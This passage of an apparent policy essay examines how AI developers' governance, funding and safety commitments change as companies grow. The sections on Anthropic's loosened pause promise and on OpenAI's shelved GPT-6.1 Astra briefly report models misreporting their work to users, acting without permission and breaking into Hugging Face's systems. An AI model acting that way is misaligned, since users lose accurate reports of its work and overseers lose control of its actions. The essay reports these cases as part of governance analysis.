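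A contract gives someone who wants the chips the right to sue. Suppose the company in the example signs a ten-year contract to supply an independent research institute with 20,000 chips. If it fails to supply them, it must pay what it would cost the institute to rent the same capacity elsewhere. Short-term prices are high when chips are scarce, so breaking the contract would cost the most when the company was most tempted to do it. The contract's main weakness is that the institute might not sue, because it would probably want to study the company's unreleased models and the company could refuse it access.

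A company can also fund a reservation with shares, because their value rises with the company's. In October 2026, five years after it was founded, Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* that it was committing 5% of its shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholders' approval. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026), Anthropic had transferred about 847 million non-voting shares by the time of its IPO, worth $70 billion at the offer price.

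The board can add up to 2% of the company's shares to the fund each time the share price rises by half. The first threshold is $124.50 and the next is $186.75. The price has to close above a threshold on at least 90 of 120 consecutive trading days. If it settled at $200, the fund could receive another 4%, but the board would be free to add nothing.

Anthropic has not reserved any of this money for safety work. It says it keeps safety research inside the company because the research also has commercial value. It intends the fund for other purposes, such as large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups of people. It says the fund could, for example, address AI's disruption of jobs.

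Outsiders would also find it hard to hold the fund to any purpose. The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so Anthropic still controls the shares. Anthropic's board decides how to spend the money until it approves separate rules for the fund. After that, four managers will decide, initially three of Anthropic's co-founders and Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust. Anthropic chose this form over a tax-exempt charity for flexibility, which probably means that no attorney general could protect the fund's purpose as two attorneys general protected OpenAI's. The co-founders can also withdraw their separate pledges to give away most of their own shares.

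A separate charity with the same shares and a written duty to pay for safety research would be much harder for Anthropic to overrule. If it sold 1% of the shares each year at the offer price, it could spend about $700 million a year on computing power. The OpenAI Foundation shows that a charity can hold a stake on this scale. But like the foundation, the charity could lose money if safety work delayed the company's products. It would also need a contract for access to unreleased models with the company it was meant to keep in check.

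## Which promises about testing and release get harder, and which get easier?

Companies can promise to test models or hold back dangerous ones without a shareholder vote, so growth mainly affects how much these promises cost. Testing takes up a smaller share of a large company's budget, but holding back a model can cost it a great deal.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when the company was two years old. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Claude 2, its model at the time, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Each level required stronger safeguards than the one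 below. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build a more capable model but couldn't yet put the required safeguards in place.

Anthropic's promise to pause did not depend on what rivals did. The company wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the pause as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

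Anthropic loosened the promise on 24 February 2026. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from the stricter safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. The term covers models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. If Anthropic clearly leads its competitors, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is level with a rival that takes few precautions.

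Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests had produced unclear results. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. Anthropic had introduced the level 3 safeguards at "reasonable costs", but thought the higher levels might be impossible for one company to meet alone.

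The policy itself emphasises competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, though it acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some of them now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. In November 2026 The Next Web reported on a statement that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had organised, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision as one of their reasons.

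Anthropic had said from the start that it would revise the policy as it learned more, but outsiders can't rely much on a promise to stop that the company can rewrite before it has to stop. Under the 2026 policy, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic had issued three further versions by the end of May.

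In February, Anthropic also committed to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months and having outside experts review some of these reports. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose risks anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report. Anthropic promised to explain more about its decisions but left itself more freedom to continue.

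### The model OpenAI held back

Seven months later, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, describes it as a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons.

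GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

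The executives could make this decision themselves, but if they had gone ahead, the foundation's safety committee could still have halted the release.

OpenAI may not have given up much. Customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work, so the model's safety problems were also commercial problems. OpenAI also already had a new flagship to sell. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks earlier. Mowshowitz reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

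OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra is better evidence that a large company will accept a costly delay. The danger in this case was the model's ability to find unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It also paused some training for two weeks after other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. It held back a large training run for future versions until 28 August. It released GPT-6 Astra with limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

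OpenAI proposed a stricter rule for training on the day it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on their most advanced models. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind that aviation and nuclear companies use, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now.

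### Can a large company wait more easily?

Suppose a startup has $12 million in the bank, spends $2 million a month, and has no product on sale. Its first model fails a safety test, and fixing it takes four months. The delay uses up $8 million and leaves the startup two months to find customers or new investors.

A large company earns $1 billion a month from its existing models and expects a new one to raise that by 10%. The same four-month delay costs it $400 million in sales. That is fifty times what the startup spent, but only about 3% of the large company's yearly revenue, and no jobs depend on it.

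The large company would lose another $100 million every month if a tenth of its customers moved to a rival permanently instead of waiting. Many of Anthropic's business customers are free to switch.

A company's other products help it less when it has to stop developing all of its more capable models. After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI could move on to the next model. Under Anthropic's 2023 promise, a company that couldn't meet the safeguards for the next level would have had to stop work on the next model too. Its existing products would bring in money for a while, but each month of the pause would give rivals more time to overtake all of them. A large company can therefore delay one model more easily than a startup can, but a long pause on all more capable models may threaten it just as much as it would a startup.

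### Why testing gets cheaper with size

Experts have to design the tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and their work costs about the same whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million. Internal auditors and outside testers have to do much of the same work whatever the company's size. Security also has a large fixed cost, because a thief who can break into a big company's computers can break into a small one's.

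The table shows an invented yearly programme at two companies. The small one releases one model a year and the large one releases six.

| | Small company | Large company |
|---|---:|---:|
| Evaluation team | $4 million | $8 million |
| Internal audit | $1 million | $3 million |
| Outside testers | $1 million | $6 million |
| Security | $6 million | $43 million |
| Whole programme | $12 million | $60 million |
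| Company's yearly budget | $60 million | $12 billion |
| Programme's share of budget | 20% | 0.5% |

The large company spends five times as much on safety as the small one, but its budget is two hundred times as big. If the small company also spent 0.5% of its budget on safety, it would have to run the whole programme on $300,000, which might not pay for one good security engineer and an outside test.

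Some costs grow with the business. A larger company has more staff who might leak a model and attracts more capable thieves, which is why security costs much more in the right-hand column. Monitoring users also costs more as their number rises. Anthropic's remark about "reasonable costs" fits the argument but includes no figures. In a footnote to its 2026 policy, the company says that any system for checking developers' safety arguments should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work.

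A small company can reduce the burden of testing by sharing testers with others, or by starting with only the tests its models need. Anthropic did something similar in 2023, when it tied its strictest requirements to capabilities its models did not yet have.

### Do larger or older developers promise more?

If the fixed costs of testing were the main obstacle, we would expect larger developers to have made stronger promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total score.

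A policy scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% for a moderately detailed commitment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. "We will" scores higher than "we may consider". One researcher scored each criterion, and two others then reviewed all the scores.

| Company | Founded | Overall score | Score for assigning responsibility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 34% | 49% |
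| OpenAI | 2015 | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 2018 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 2004 | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1998 (Google) | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 1975 | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 1994 | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 2023 | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 1993 | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 2022 | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 1999 | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 2019 | 8% | 7% |

The six companies founded since 2015 averaged 21% overall, compared with 17% for the six founded before 2005. The younger group's lead comes entirely from Anthropic and OpenAI, since the other four companies in that group averaged 15%.

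The comparison also leaves out developers that published no policy. Stelling and colleagues name six, including Mistral and Inflection AI, that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one but hadn't done so. All six were founded in 2019 or later, so counting each as zero would lower the younger group's average to 10.5%, well below the older group's.

The relationship between company size and score is also mixed. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia are among the most valuable companies in the world, yet they scored only between 16% and 21%. Magic and Cohere, two of the smallest developers, scored 11% and 8%. Fixed costs may hold back the smallest companies, but beyond some point more money doesn't seem to produce stronger promises. With only 12 companies, a single new policy could change these averages, so the pattern is only suggestive.

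The policies often left out even easy measures. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. Only six of the companies were unlisted, so at least one of those seven policies came from a listed company, and listed companies of that size normally have internal auditors already.

The scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without the published test results it had promised. SaferAI, which produced the assessment, had helped G42 write its policy. Anthropic's score is for the version of its policy in force before February 2026, so it does not reflect the weaker promise to pause or the new reporting duties.

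A company could score 54%, three times the median of 18%, by copying the best promise that any company has already written for each criterion.

### Growth or competition?

Anthropic's promise to pause grew weaker as the company became larger and its rivals became stronger, so the timing can't show which change was responsible. The terms of the 2026 policy are more informative, because whether Anthropic must delay a model depends on how capable and careful its competitors are, not on its own revenue or number of investors. Under those terms, a tiny company in a close race could release a model that a huge company with a clear lead would have to delay.

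A company would probably rather blame its competitors than its own commercial interests, so these terms don't settle the question. But young companies have weakened their promises too. xAI was about two years old in August 2025, when it published a final safety policy that left out specific danger thresholds that had appeared in the draft. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability.

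In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies which measure their risks against one another's could lower their standards together.

Companies facing the same competition can still make different choices. In August 2026, OpenAI announced it was pausing some model work, days after Anthropic had insisted its safeguards were good enough to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing to go public. The break-in at Hugging Face probably explains OpenAI's decision better than the company's size does.

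Growth can make it more expensive to fall behind a rival. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that investors have bet on speed and that the money already spent on computing capacity can't be recovered. If a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts falls behind, it loses future sales, as a startup would, and still has to pay for the chips.

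Promising early does little to solve a problem caused by rivals. When Anthropic was two years old, it promised to pause, and it loosened that promise before it was five. If a pause is too risky for one company, several would have to accept the same rule. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate at each of a series of thresholds, but has not said where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass it.

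## Should funders require safety structures when a company is founded?

Founders can decide early who will sit on the board when competition gets harder, even though they can't end the race with their rivals on their own. Their first funders can ask for a say in choosing the board. Some of the early funding for today's leading AI companies came from people who worried about AI, and at OpenAI that funding came with a board seat.

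### What $30 million got at OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017), a grantmaker that funds work on the risks of advanced AI, recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. The $30 million total was nearly as much as the $38 million Elon Musk gave in OpenAI's early years. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership in which its own executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy said the case for the grant depended more on this role than on what the money would pay for.

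The board seat gave Karnofsky influence at first, since he was one of only four directors OpenAI listed after Musk left in 2018. Microsoft invested $1 billion the following year without getting a seat. In 2023 it learned of Sam Altman's dismissal only moments beforehand, according to Fried and Reiter. The comparison makes the grant look slightly better than it should, because Microsoft's money did buy a claim on profits and a large customer for its servers.

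Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined that September, and OpenAI (2021) praised her expertise in AI policy. Open Philanthropy had not announced any right to choose Karnofsky's successor, so its link to the board depended on whom the other directors wanted. Toner was one of the four directors who dismissed Altman. If she had voted the other way, the board would have split three to three. She lost her seat when he returned, and nobody from Open Philanthropy replaced her.

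Even while it lasted, the seat did not guarantee access to information. Toner testified in May 2026 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026).

The funder, Open Philanthropy, disclosed in 2017 that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Four years later the Amodeis helped found Anthropic, a direct competitor. Altman reportedly clashed with Toner over her paper that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic. Such ties make it easier for executives to dismiss a director's objections, though none of this shows that either director favoured Anthropic.

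Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI wanted Open Philanthropy's endorsement more than its money. If he was right, a respected safety funder can ask for more than its money alone would buy. But the funder gives its endorsement when it makes the grant, and can't easily take it back if the company stops listening.

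### What early investors got at Anthropic and DeepMind

According to Anthropic, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longtime donor to AI safety work, led its $124 million Series A in 2021. Neither he nor the company has published any safety condition attached to the money. But the Series A investors did get votes, including in one of the two ways to change or end the trust that Anthropic set up two years later.

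Later investors in Anthropic got different terms, and caring about safety did not by itself get an investor more power. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder also gave money to AI safety, bought much of the Series B stock in 2022, but those shares have no votes, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The next year, a partner at Spark Capital, an ordinary venture firm, joined the board in connection with the Series C (Anthropic). Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy was also a director until 2024, but it is unclear whether any investor had a right to fill his seat.

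DeepMind's known safety conditions came from its founders when they sold the company, not from its first investors. *DeepMind and Google* reports that the lab initially raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Peter Thiel. Thiel believed in very powerful AI but worried mainly that it would arrive too slowly. Early investors made a 5,000% return on the sale to Google, which would have turned his stake into about £71 million.

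By 2026 Google had agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons, according to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. DeepMind's early investors had no say in that agreement, because the sale twelve years before had also ended whatever rights came with their shares.

### What newer labs chose

Two of the best-known labs founded since 2024 are led by people who were at OpenAI during its board crisis. Ilya Sutskever, who voted to dismiss Altman, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Mira Murati, whom the board named interim chief executive, started Thinking Machines in 2025. Fried and Reiter observe that neither lab gave a mission guardian power over its investors (cited in Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

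Safe Superintelligence promises "one goal and one product" and says its team, investors and business model are aligned with that goal. A lab with nothing else to sell has less reason to rush out an unsafe product. But Safe Superintelligence began as an ordinary for-profit company, and its public statement of purpose gives outsiders no power to hold it to that plan.

Thinking Machines is a public benefit corporation, and Murati reportedly has more votes on its board than all the other directors combined. With that majority, she could quickly adopt a strict testing rule or drop one already in place.

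A safety funder would have had little bargaining power with Thinking Machines anyway. Open Philanthropy's $30 million would have been 24% of Anthropic's Series A, but only 1.5% of the $2 billion that Thinking Machines raised. Other investors can have conflicts of interest too. The lab's lead investor was Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen is a director of Meta. Axios noted this connection when one of the lab's co-founders left for Meta.

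Less famous companies generally start with no special protection. Snappr News' *Eric Ries Warns of a Looming AI Governance Crisis* (2026) reports that the vast majority of new AI ventures still use conventional structures.

### Why the first investment rarely brings a say

Early startups now raise money mainly through the simple agreement for future equity, or SAFE, according to *Safeonomics* (Weiss, 2026). Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, introduced the SAFE in 2013 as a simpler substitute for the convertible note. A SAFE has no interest and no repayment date.

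Suppose a funder puts $500,000 into a startup on a SAFE with a valuation cap of $10 million. Under the usual version, the SAFE converts into about 5% of the company just before the next priced round, even if the new investors value the company at $40 million. If they then buy 20%, the funder ends up with 4%. Until the conversion, the funder has no vote and the directors owe it no fiduciary duties, as *Crowdfunding and the Not-So-Safe SAFE* explains. Afterwards, the funder holds preferred stock, but the new lead investor will usually have negotiated the rights attached to that stock.

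Early investors lack control by choice. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Future Equity, Present Value* (2026) points out that they don't need or want governance rights while a startup is still experimenting. Weiss's *A Theory of Seed Financing* (2025) adds that control costs the earliest investors more than later ones and is worth less to them, partly because founders know much more about the business than they do.

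A safety funder doesn't need much control at the seed stage, since a company with three employees and no model is not dangerous. It wants a say years later, which a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity) doesn't promise. The funder shouldn't expect a court to grant it one, either. Weiss criticises judges who stretch the general duty of good faith to give SAFE holders protections they never bargained for. A funder can instead insist on buying stock, or ask for a separate agreement alongside the SAFE.

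The law firm Mintz has developed a newer instrument that might combine the two, called "Series SAFE Preferred Stock". Farrell Fritz's *When SAFE Is Stock* describes it as an attempt to fix some of the legal gaps in SAFEs. Because it is stock, a company could presumably write a safety right into its terms.

### A right that waits

The separate agreement could create a springing right, like the one that phased in the power of Anthropic's trust. The founders would add one special share to the charter while they were still the only shareholders. The share would have no claim on profits, and it would have no power until the company became large. The figures below are illustrative.

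| Question | Possible term |
|---|---|
| When does the right take effect? | When the company has raised $200 million, counting loans and computing credits, or has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations |
| What does it do? | Lets the holder elect and replace one director, who receives safety test results and advance notice of major releases |
| Who holds it? | A nonprofit with no shares in this company or its competitors, which cannot sell the right |
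| What ends it? | Ten years in force, six months with the seat empty, or two years in which the company develops no large models |
| How can investors remove it? | With the holder's consent, or with 80% of shareholders' votes after 90 days' public notice |

Anthropic used much larger sums. Fried and Reiter describe a version of its charter that gave the trust a second board seat once the company had raised $5 billion, or in May 2026 if that came first. A lower figure suits a single seat, because one director can't take over the company. Using both funding and training runs as triggers also makes the right harder to avoid. A company that funds itself may never raise $200 million, and one that adapts other companies' models may never do a large training run.

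The right to choose a safety director should not be attached to the funder's shares in the company. FTX went bankrupt in the same year it invested in Anthropic, and its administrators later sold the stake to other investors. If the stake had carried that right, the buyers might have acquired it too.

Finding a holder without conflicts of interest may be harder than drafting the clause. Christiano advised Open Philanthropy while he worked at OpenAI, became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust in 2023, and has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Jason Matheny, another of the first trustees, left over a possible conflict. Few people know enough about AI to do this job well, and many of them have worked for, advised or funded one of the companies involved.

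The right would be hardest to keep if a later investor offered, say, $300 million on condition that the safety director leave. The company could offer the holder a donation in exchange for its consent, and $20 million would tempt most nonprofits. The agreement should therefore forbid payment and let the holder give up the right only for something at least as protective, such as a trust with more seats. It should also cover mergers, which companies have used to get around investors' vetoes. Investors who can't accept the director would still have the 80% vote, which weakens the right but may make the next investor willing to sign.

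One director on a board of seven can read the test results, ask why a warning was ignored and put an objection in the minutes, but can't stop a release that the other six want. One director can decide a close vote, though, as at OpenAI in 2023.

### Is it worth asking?

A right to add a safety director to the board costs very little at the start if it takes effect only once a company grows large enough. If a funder backs 100 AI startups and spends $5,000 on lawyers for each agreement, the total is $500,000. If two of the startups grow large enough to trigger the right, the funder has paid $250,000 for each board seat. The other 98 companies never have to add a safety director.

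That calculation assumes every founder signs. The founders most likely to build a leading AI company also have the most investors to choose from, so they can most easily refuse. If those two refuse, the funder is left with 98 agreements that never take effect. A funder that insists on the right may also lose the chance to influence those founders in other ways.

Asking for a safety structure is useful even when founders can refuse, because the funder learns from their answer before it invests. A founder may describe safety as the point of the company but reject a single board seat that might not be created for years. There may be a good reason, such as a co-founder's objection or a better structure already in the charter. If there isn't, the funder should probably trust the company's other safety promises less.

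Eric Ries, who wrote *The Lean Startup*, thinks founders should act before investors press them. According to Snappr News, he told an audience in June 2026 that founding commitments usually give way through many small compromises after growth investors join the board. He said founders often respond to the subject with, "Sounds too hard. I don't know. I'm too scared." His evidence comes from conversations rather than a comparison of companies that did and didn't act early, but it is consistent with what happens to investors' consent as a company grows.

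Founders would find a safety structure less daunting if they could use a standard form. SAFEs spread quickly after Y Combinator offered startups one, and a large accelerator could do the same for a springing right to appoint a safety director. The comparison is imperfect because a SAFE saved both sides time and money, while a safety director mainly benefits people outside the deal. But founders would at least not have to draft the clause themselves or explain to later investors why only their company had one.

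Fried and Reiter doubt that guardians at only one or two companies would do much good, because companies without guardians would rush to take the profitable opportunities that the others gave up. This objection is strongest against guardians who can block a product. A lone director would rarely force a company to give up an opportunity, so rivals would gain less, but the public would also get less protection.

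The money can also do harm. When Open Philanthropy made its grant, most of OpenAI's work was on making AI more capable, and the grant was for general support, so it helped pay for that work. A funder that would have backed the company anyway loses little by asking for a board seat, but one that backs a lab only to get the seat may speed up the work its director is supposed to oversee.

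## Should regulators require safety structures at founding?

A funder can only ask a startup to appoint a safety director, but a legislature could require it, so even the most sought-after founders couldn't refuse. However, the requirement might also apply to thousands of startups that will never build a dangerous model. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), argues that required structures must change decisions at a wide range of companies and must not destroy the value they are supposed to protect, for example by driving away the money and staff that useful AI needs.

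Weiss doubts that mission guardians, profit caps or special legal forms reliably meet these conditions. He bases his argument on how startups raise money and make decisions, because two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, are too few to generalise from.

His doubts about legal form are the easiest to accept. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation can already favour safety if they can plausibly connect it to long-term value. Courts rarely second-guess them, and venture investors who sue founders risk their reputation with other founders. Making every AI company become a public benefit corporation would therefore change little, especially since that status allows caution but does not require it.

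### Can guardians resist the people who supply the money?

Venture investors usually invest in stages, so they can demand a faster release in return for the next payment. A cloud company that supplies a startup's chips has similar power, and so does a founder the startup can't replace. OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 but had to take him back.

To illustrate the problem, Weiss describes a startup with one product and one investor. A guardian who cares only about society controls the company. A safety feature would make the product worth 10 units more to society but less profitable. The investor threatens to let the company close unless it releases the product immediately, without the feature.

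The table shows what society gets in three versions of this example. The last column is an addition to Weiss's example and assumes the product would be profitable without the feature.

| Product's value to society without the feature | Value with the feature | Guardian under no pressure | Guardian facing the threat | Board that cares only about profit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −15 | −5 | 0 | 0 | −15 |
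| −5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 5 |

In the bottom row, the guardian gives in because a product worth 5 is better than no product, and society loses the 10 units that the feature would have added. Weiss points out that only a guardian determined to minimise risk above all else would refuse to give in, and that guardian would also block useful products.

Weiss compares the threatened guardian with one who faces no threat. A regulator would also want to compare a company that has a threatened guardian with one that has no guardian. Compared with having no guardian, the threatened guardian prevents a harm of 15 in the top row and 5 in the middle row, and makes no difference in the bottom row. So even a guardian who often gives in can be worth having when a product would do more harm than good.

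The investor may also be bluffing, since closing the company would destroy the investment. The threat works only because the guardian is free to give in. If the law required the feature, the investor would have to choose between a somewhat less profitable product and nothing, and society would get 15 in the bottom row instead of 5. A regulator could do this by setting rules for the product, regardless of who sits on the board.

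### Do guardians know enough?

A guardian with no shares has less reason to put profit first, but may still make bad decisions. Weiss argues that founders understand their technology much better than outside directors do, especially before there is a product to examine. A guardian who suspects the founders of playing down a risk might block something harmless.

How much this matters depends on the product. Weiss gives the example of an AI system that picks targets for nuclear missiles. Anyone can see what could go wrong, but it takes technical skill to judge whether the operators could lose control of it. A program that recommends music may be technically simple, but it takes some knowledge of society to notice that it might narrow people's exposure to other cultures. A guardian with a background in public policy would be more useful at the company making the music program than at the one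 making the targeting system.

Guardians don't need to know as much as the founders if they can hire an outside tester or insist on seeing the results of the company's own tests. OpenAI's directors could have known about ChatGPT before its launch, without any more technical skill, if someone had told them. Weiss himself suggests that professional guardians could serve several startups, which would spread the cost of their expertise.

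But his objection is a serious problem for a rule that applies at founding. Such a rule would require guardians for every new AI company when outsiders can learn the least about its products. The few qualified people already keep turning up at OpenAI, Anthropic and their funders. If the rule covered a thousand startups, most of the seats would probably go to people who couldn't evaluate a model.

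### Can investors get round a profit cap?

A cap on profits has little effect on an investor who wants something other than a return on its shares. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11% of which put financial returns ahead of strategic aims such as early access to technology. In 2023, up to mid-October, deals that included corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI startups. A cloud company that invests in a startup can profit from selling it computing power, even if the startup's shares pay almost nothing.

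A cap on payouts can also lead investors to oppose safety measures. In another of Weiss's examples, two people own equal halves of a company worth $100 million. A new safety feature has an even chance of raising the company's value to $120 million or lowering it to $90 million. An owner without a cap would gain $2.5 million on average, and so supports the feature. An owner whose payout is capped at $50 million would gain nothing from the increase but could lose $5 million from the fall. That owner would lose $2.5 million on average, and so opposes the feature.

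This result depends on the safety feature being a gamble, but many safety measures are more like insurance. Suppose the same company has a 90% chance of being worth $105 million and a 10% chance of an accident that leaves it worth $55 million. Its average value is still $100 million. A feature that prevents the accident would leave it worth $99 million for certain. The uncapped owner would lose $500,000 on average and might oppose the feature. The owner with a $50 million cap would support it, because their payoff would rise from an average of $47.75 million to a certain $49.5 million.

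Profit caps can therefore encourage or discourage caution, depending on their level and on the decision. In Weiss's first example, a cap of $500 million has no effect, while a cap of $5 million makes the owner indifferent to the feature. A regulator would have to choose the level before anyone knew what the company would be worth, so profit caps seem a poor requirement to impose on every startup.

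### Who would lose money and staff?

Weiss expects investors to pay less for shares in a company where a guardian can block a sale, and some founders to work less hard if a guardian can replace them. Employees may prefer a competitor that offers uncapped shares. Investors look at dozens of startups for each one they fund, so an unfamiliar structure may be enough for them to reject a company.

Anthropic's record is evidence against this, at least for companies like it. Fried and Reiter note that it raised $30 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $380 billion, with its trust in place. Weiss answers that "celebrity" startups can get away with terms that would ruin an ordinary one. Anthropic's early funding rounds were ten to twenty times the usual size.

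That answer is convincing for ordinary startups, but it also limits his objection. Companies that develop the most powerful models need enormous sums, so they are nearly always ones that investors compete to fund. If those companies can bear the cost, Weiss's second condition is a much stronger argument against a rule for all startups than against one for the largest developers.

A rule would also remove one obstacle to adopting safety structures. Weiss cites a finding that 85% of the startup charters filed in 2022 used the National Venture Capital Association's model. A company that departs from the model today has to explain why, which it wouldn't have to do for a clause the law required in every charter. Investors could still put their money into other industries or countries, and a profit cap would reduce their returns however familiar it became.

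In a summary of an earlier draft published by ECGI, a corporate governance institute, Weiss has also suggested that these structures may work better as publicity than as a way to enforce a commitment to safety. If so, a legal requirement would remove even their publicity value, because a company can't distinguish itself by doing what every competitor has to do.

### Why a common rule might still help

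Fried and Reiter advise regulators not to count on most companies to voluntarily install guardians whom investors can't remove. They also doubt that one or two companies with guardians would achieve much while their rivals carried on without them. Both points favour a rule that covers all companies.

In the earlier example, a large company delayed a model for four months and permanently lost customers to a rival. If the rival has to delay too, customers have less reason to leave. The company still loses the extra sales it would have made during the delay, but it avoids the permanent loss of customers, which could soon be the larger loss.

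Requiring every AI company to have a board that can delay dangerous models would only partly protect cautious companies from losing customers to competitors. If five companies each had such a board, four might delay their dangerous models while the fifth released one, and the four would lose customers just as they would today. A rule that barred all five from releasing any model that failed a safety test would work better. The boards would still be useful for risks the test missed and for internal decisions made long before a release.

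A law that put irremovable guardians in charge of every AI company would also spread the risk that Fried and Reiter see in Ben & Jerry's. Investors can avoid that risk at a single company by not buying its shares, but under such a law they could avoid it only by not investing in AI companies at all.

### When current laws begin to apply

Legislators have so far regulated what large developers do and disclose, but have not required any particular board or charter. The table compares the main laws. The California column is based on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the state's law, and the New York column is based on the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which amended the state's RAISE Act.

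| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations to train a model | The same | More than 10²⁵ operations, above which the law presumes "systemic risk" |
| Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | More than $500 million in the previous year | The same | None |
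| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

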